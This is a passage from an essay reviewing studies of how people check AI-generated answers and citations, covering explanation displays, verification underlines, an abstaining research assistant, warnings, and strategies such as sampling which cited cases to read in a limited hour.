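The last two rows are estimates, calculated from the two rows above by assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made very different kinds of mistake. Their d′ scores, which measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones, are roughly 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The explanations therefore seem to have made people much readier to accept answers, without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

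In 100 answers, someone given passages would miss about 6 errors and reject about 11 right answers. Someone given explanations would miss about 18 errors and reject only one right answer. Passages are the better choice unless rejecting a right answer is at least 20% worse than accepting a wrong one, which seems unlikely when the answer concerns an appeal deadline.

The experiment did not fairly test the explanations as a check on the answers. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. A model told to look for errors might have helped more.

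Passages have limits too. For answers that summarised or listed several points, accuracy was highest with the full article, though its lead over the passages could be due to chance. The software picked paragraphs that shared words with the answer, so it could leave out an exception that used different words. The study tested only whether answers matched an article, not whether a source applied to someone's case.

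### Coloured underlines and claim-by-claim evidence

Some designers try to get people to check while they read. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI tool that quoted research documents. In one version, a coloured underline showed how closely each quotation matched its source, from green for a strong match to red for a weak one.

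With the underlines, participants moved the mouse over a citation or quotation 21.4 times on average, compared with 3.5 times without them. But about 95% of those 21.4 hovers were over the underlines, which the other version didn't have. Total hovers over the ordinary citation numbers, across all participants, fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened a source 2.6 times on average with underlines and 1.8 times without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

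Of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red, 79 were wrong. However, a green underline shows only that the words appear in the source. Average trust in the AI rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Xu and colleagues suggest that the underlines may help people calibrate their trust, but did not measure whether people caught more unsound claims.

A more detailed display lowered trust. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) split AI answers and research papers into separate claims, then showed which claims in the answer had support and which claims in the papers the answer had left out. In the study, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written text with this display and with ordinary citations. Trust was 3.68 out of 7 with the display and 4.22 with ordinary citations. But participants kept about as much of the AI's text either way, and found the display harder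 to use.

Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and spend less time checking. The measure of reliance counted how many words people changed, so correcting one decisive error would hardly have affected it. Greater caution didn't lead to more editing, but people may still have made better edits.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment with a simpler prompt. Researchers at the consulting firm Accenture used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI text, and their accuracy rose without a significant increase in the time they took. Unlike a green underline, this kind of highlight directs the reader to something that may be wrong.

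### A tool that declines to answer

AVA, the World Bank's AI research assistant, searches more than 4,000 of the bank's reports, links its claims to the pages they are based on, and is meant to decline to answer when the evidence is too thin or contradictory. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied its use over several months through logs, surveys and 20 interviews.

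Linking to a page lets readers check whether the source supports a claim without searching through a long report. The people interviewed liked this feature, and none reported a mismatch between a claim and its source. But they checked selectively, usually when a claim was surprising or contained a number. They might not check a plausible misreading, and a 30-day deadline wouldn't surprise most laypeople.

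AVA declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and under 10% after the library grew. The drop shows that AVA found enough evidence to answer more often, but not how accurate the extra answers were. If the library contained only the 30-day rule, AVA might find good evidence for the wrong deadline.

Most interviewees welcomed an honest "I don't know", though one said they would turn to Google after repeated refusals. A refusal may not protect people who then use a less careful tool. Access to AVA produced no significant time savings in a randomised comparison, although people who kept using it reported saving some time.

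### Warnings change little on their own

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but among the weakest. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking.

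Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail worked better and improved error-checking in three kinds of task.

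People can also become more sceptical in general and still be influenced by a particular error. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found that a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence.

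Better incentives help only partly. Scientific American also reports a Wharton School experiment in which people deferred less to faulty AI when they received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones, though some still deferred. Telling people to verify may add little if they already think they do. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance persisted. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at judging whether it was correct.

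### An hour to check 20 citations

Suppose a reader has one hour to check a brief that cites 20 real cases and misdescribes four of them. A reader who spends three minutes confirming by hand that each case exists will use the whole hour and find none of the four errors.

If reading a case properly takes 15 minutes, the reader could instead read four cases chosen at random. The chance that the brief describes all four correctly is

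(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) ≈ 0.38

The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 62%. A second hour would raise it to 90%, and reading every case would take five hours.

Four errors in 20 is plausible, a little above the rate Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a study in which about 30% of statements by GPT-4o, an older model, lacked support even with web search.

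Now suppose the conclusion depends on only four of the 20 cases, and the reader can tell which. The errors are equally likely to be anywhere in the brief.

| How the reader spends the hour | Chance of finding any misdescribed case | Chance of finding one the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that all 20 exist | 0% | 0% |
| Reading four at random | 62% | 15% |
| Reading the four that matter most | 62% | 62% |

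Choosing which cases to check makes the reader four times as likely to find an error that could undermine the conclusion, though no more likely to find an error overall. Choosing helps even more if the cases the brief relies on most are also the ones it stretches most.

A clean result is also worth more. If the four crucial cases are sound, errors in the other 16 don't threaten the conclusion. After a clean random sample, there is still a 62% chance that the brief misdescribes a crucial case, because the example fixes the number of errors at four. (A real reader wouldn't know the number, so a clean sample would be some evidence that the brief has few errors.)

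Software that confirms all 20 names in seconds is useful here only if the reader spends the hour it frees on reading.

Peer reviewers already choose what to check. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 of them and surveyed 203. The interviewees looked most closely at citations that supported important claims, such as claims about the gap a paper would fill. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, but that only "three to five" were truly important. But reviewers relied on knowing the field, and another said that 90% of citations couldn't be verified without that knowledge.

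Reviewers can miss a serious error if they choose the wrong citations to check. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 that reported little addiction among hospital patients who took narcotics. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who opened the letter could have quickly seen that limit, but reviewers who skip background citations might never open it.

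Choosing the right citations also can't reveal an authority that the brief should have cited and didn't.

### Forming a view before reading the answer

People could also write down their own view before they see the AI's. Fok and Weld note that seeing an AI's explanation first can anchor people to it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

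That experiment involved decisions about food, and the method may work differently for long answers with citations. A lawyer could spend ten minutes noting which rule seems to apply, though this would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save. A layperson usually can't do that, but could list facts that might matter, such as who the opponent is, and then check whether the answer accounts for each one.

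### Asking for the strongest contrary authority

Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A valid route to one exit doesn't show whether that exit is the nearest, but the shortest routes to all three would. They predict that only an explanation that gives all three routes would help, though they didn't test this.

The 30-day rule is valid, but it isn't the only one. A reader could ask the chatbot which rule would give a different deadline and when it applies. If the chatbot then produced the 60-day rule, a layperson would only need to know whether the opponent was a federal agency. Irons and colleagues report that explanations arguing both for and against a claim have shown promise in fact-checking and may reduce over-reliance, though not eliminate it.

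The request takes one more question and the time to read another authority. But a model that missed an exception once may miss it again, and one that always finds an objection may cast doubt on a sound answer. PsyPost describes a randomised experiment with 2,159 people in which fact checks by ChatGPT could similarly reduce trust in accurate headlines.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the citation report

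If a clean citation report makes people read less carefully, a second reader should work without it. No study seems to have tested this directly. Fok and Weld review research on groups, which suggests that a second reader helps most when one person can show the other what is wrong. Someone who finds the 60-day rule can point to the paragraph, but a disagreement about how much weight a precedent deserves is harder to settle.

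In an invented example, two readers each catch 60% of unsound conclusions and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones. If they make their mistakes independently, between them they catch 84% of the unsound conclusions but also object to 19% of the sound ones. Using two readers also doubles the reading time and adds time to resolve the extra objections. The benefit is smaller if both readers tend to miss the same exceptions.

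Using AI as the second reader is cheaper but may weaken people's own judgment. Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification* reports that 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting false information with a chatbot's help. But over the month-long study, they got worse at detecting it on their own, according to MIT News.

### Reporting each kind of accuracy separately

The example brief's scores for existence (100%) and support (80%) average 90%, which sounds reassuring. Reporting the results separately would show that all 20 cases exist, that four misdescriptions turned up, and that nobody had looked for missing authorities. This might keep readers' trust in one part from spreading to another, as separate voices seemed to do in the smart-home experiment.

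*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes showing readers how a source supports a claim, not only whether it does. The best evidence for separate reporting is indirect and comes from the studies in which descriptions of an AI's weak points improved error-checking. In *PaperTrail*, more detailed information made people warier but didn't change how much they edited, which is a reason to doubt that separate reporting would help.

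Most of the work is in producing the figures. Software can count how many of the cited cases exist, but finding out how many support the points they are cited for takes five hours of reading, and a search for missing authorities could take longer. A reader with only an hour could report that all 20 cases exist and give results for the four they read, marking the other 16 "support not checked". Adding that label takes almost no time, but it could make people distrust 16 citations when most of them are sound.
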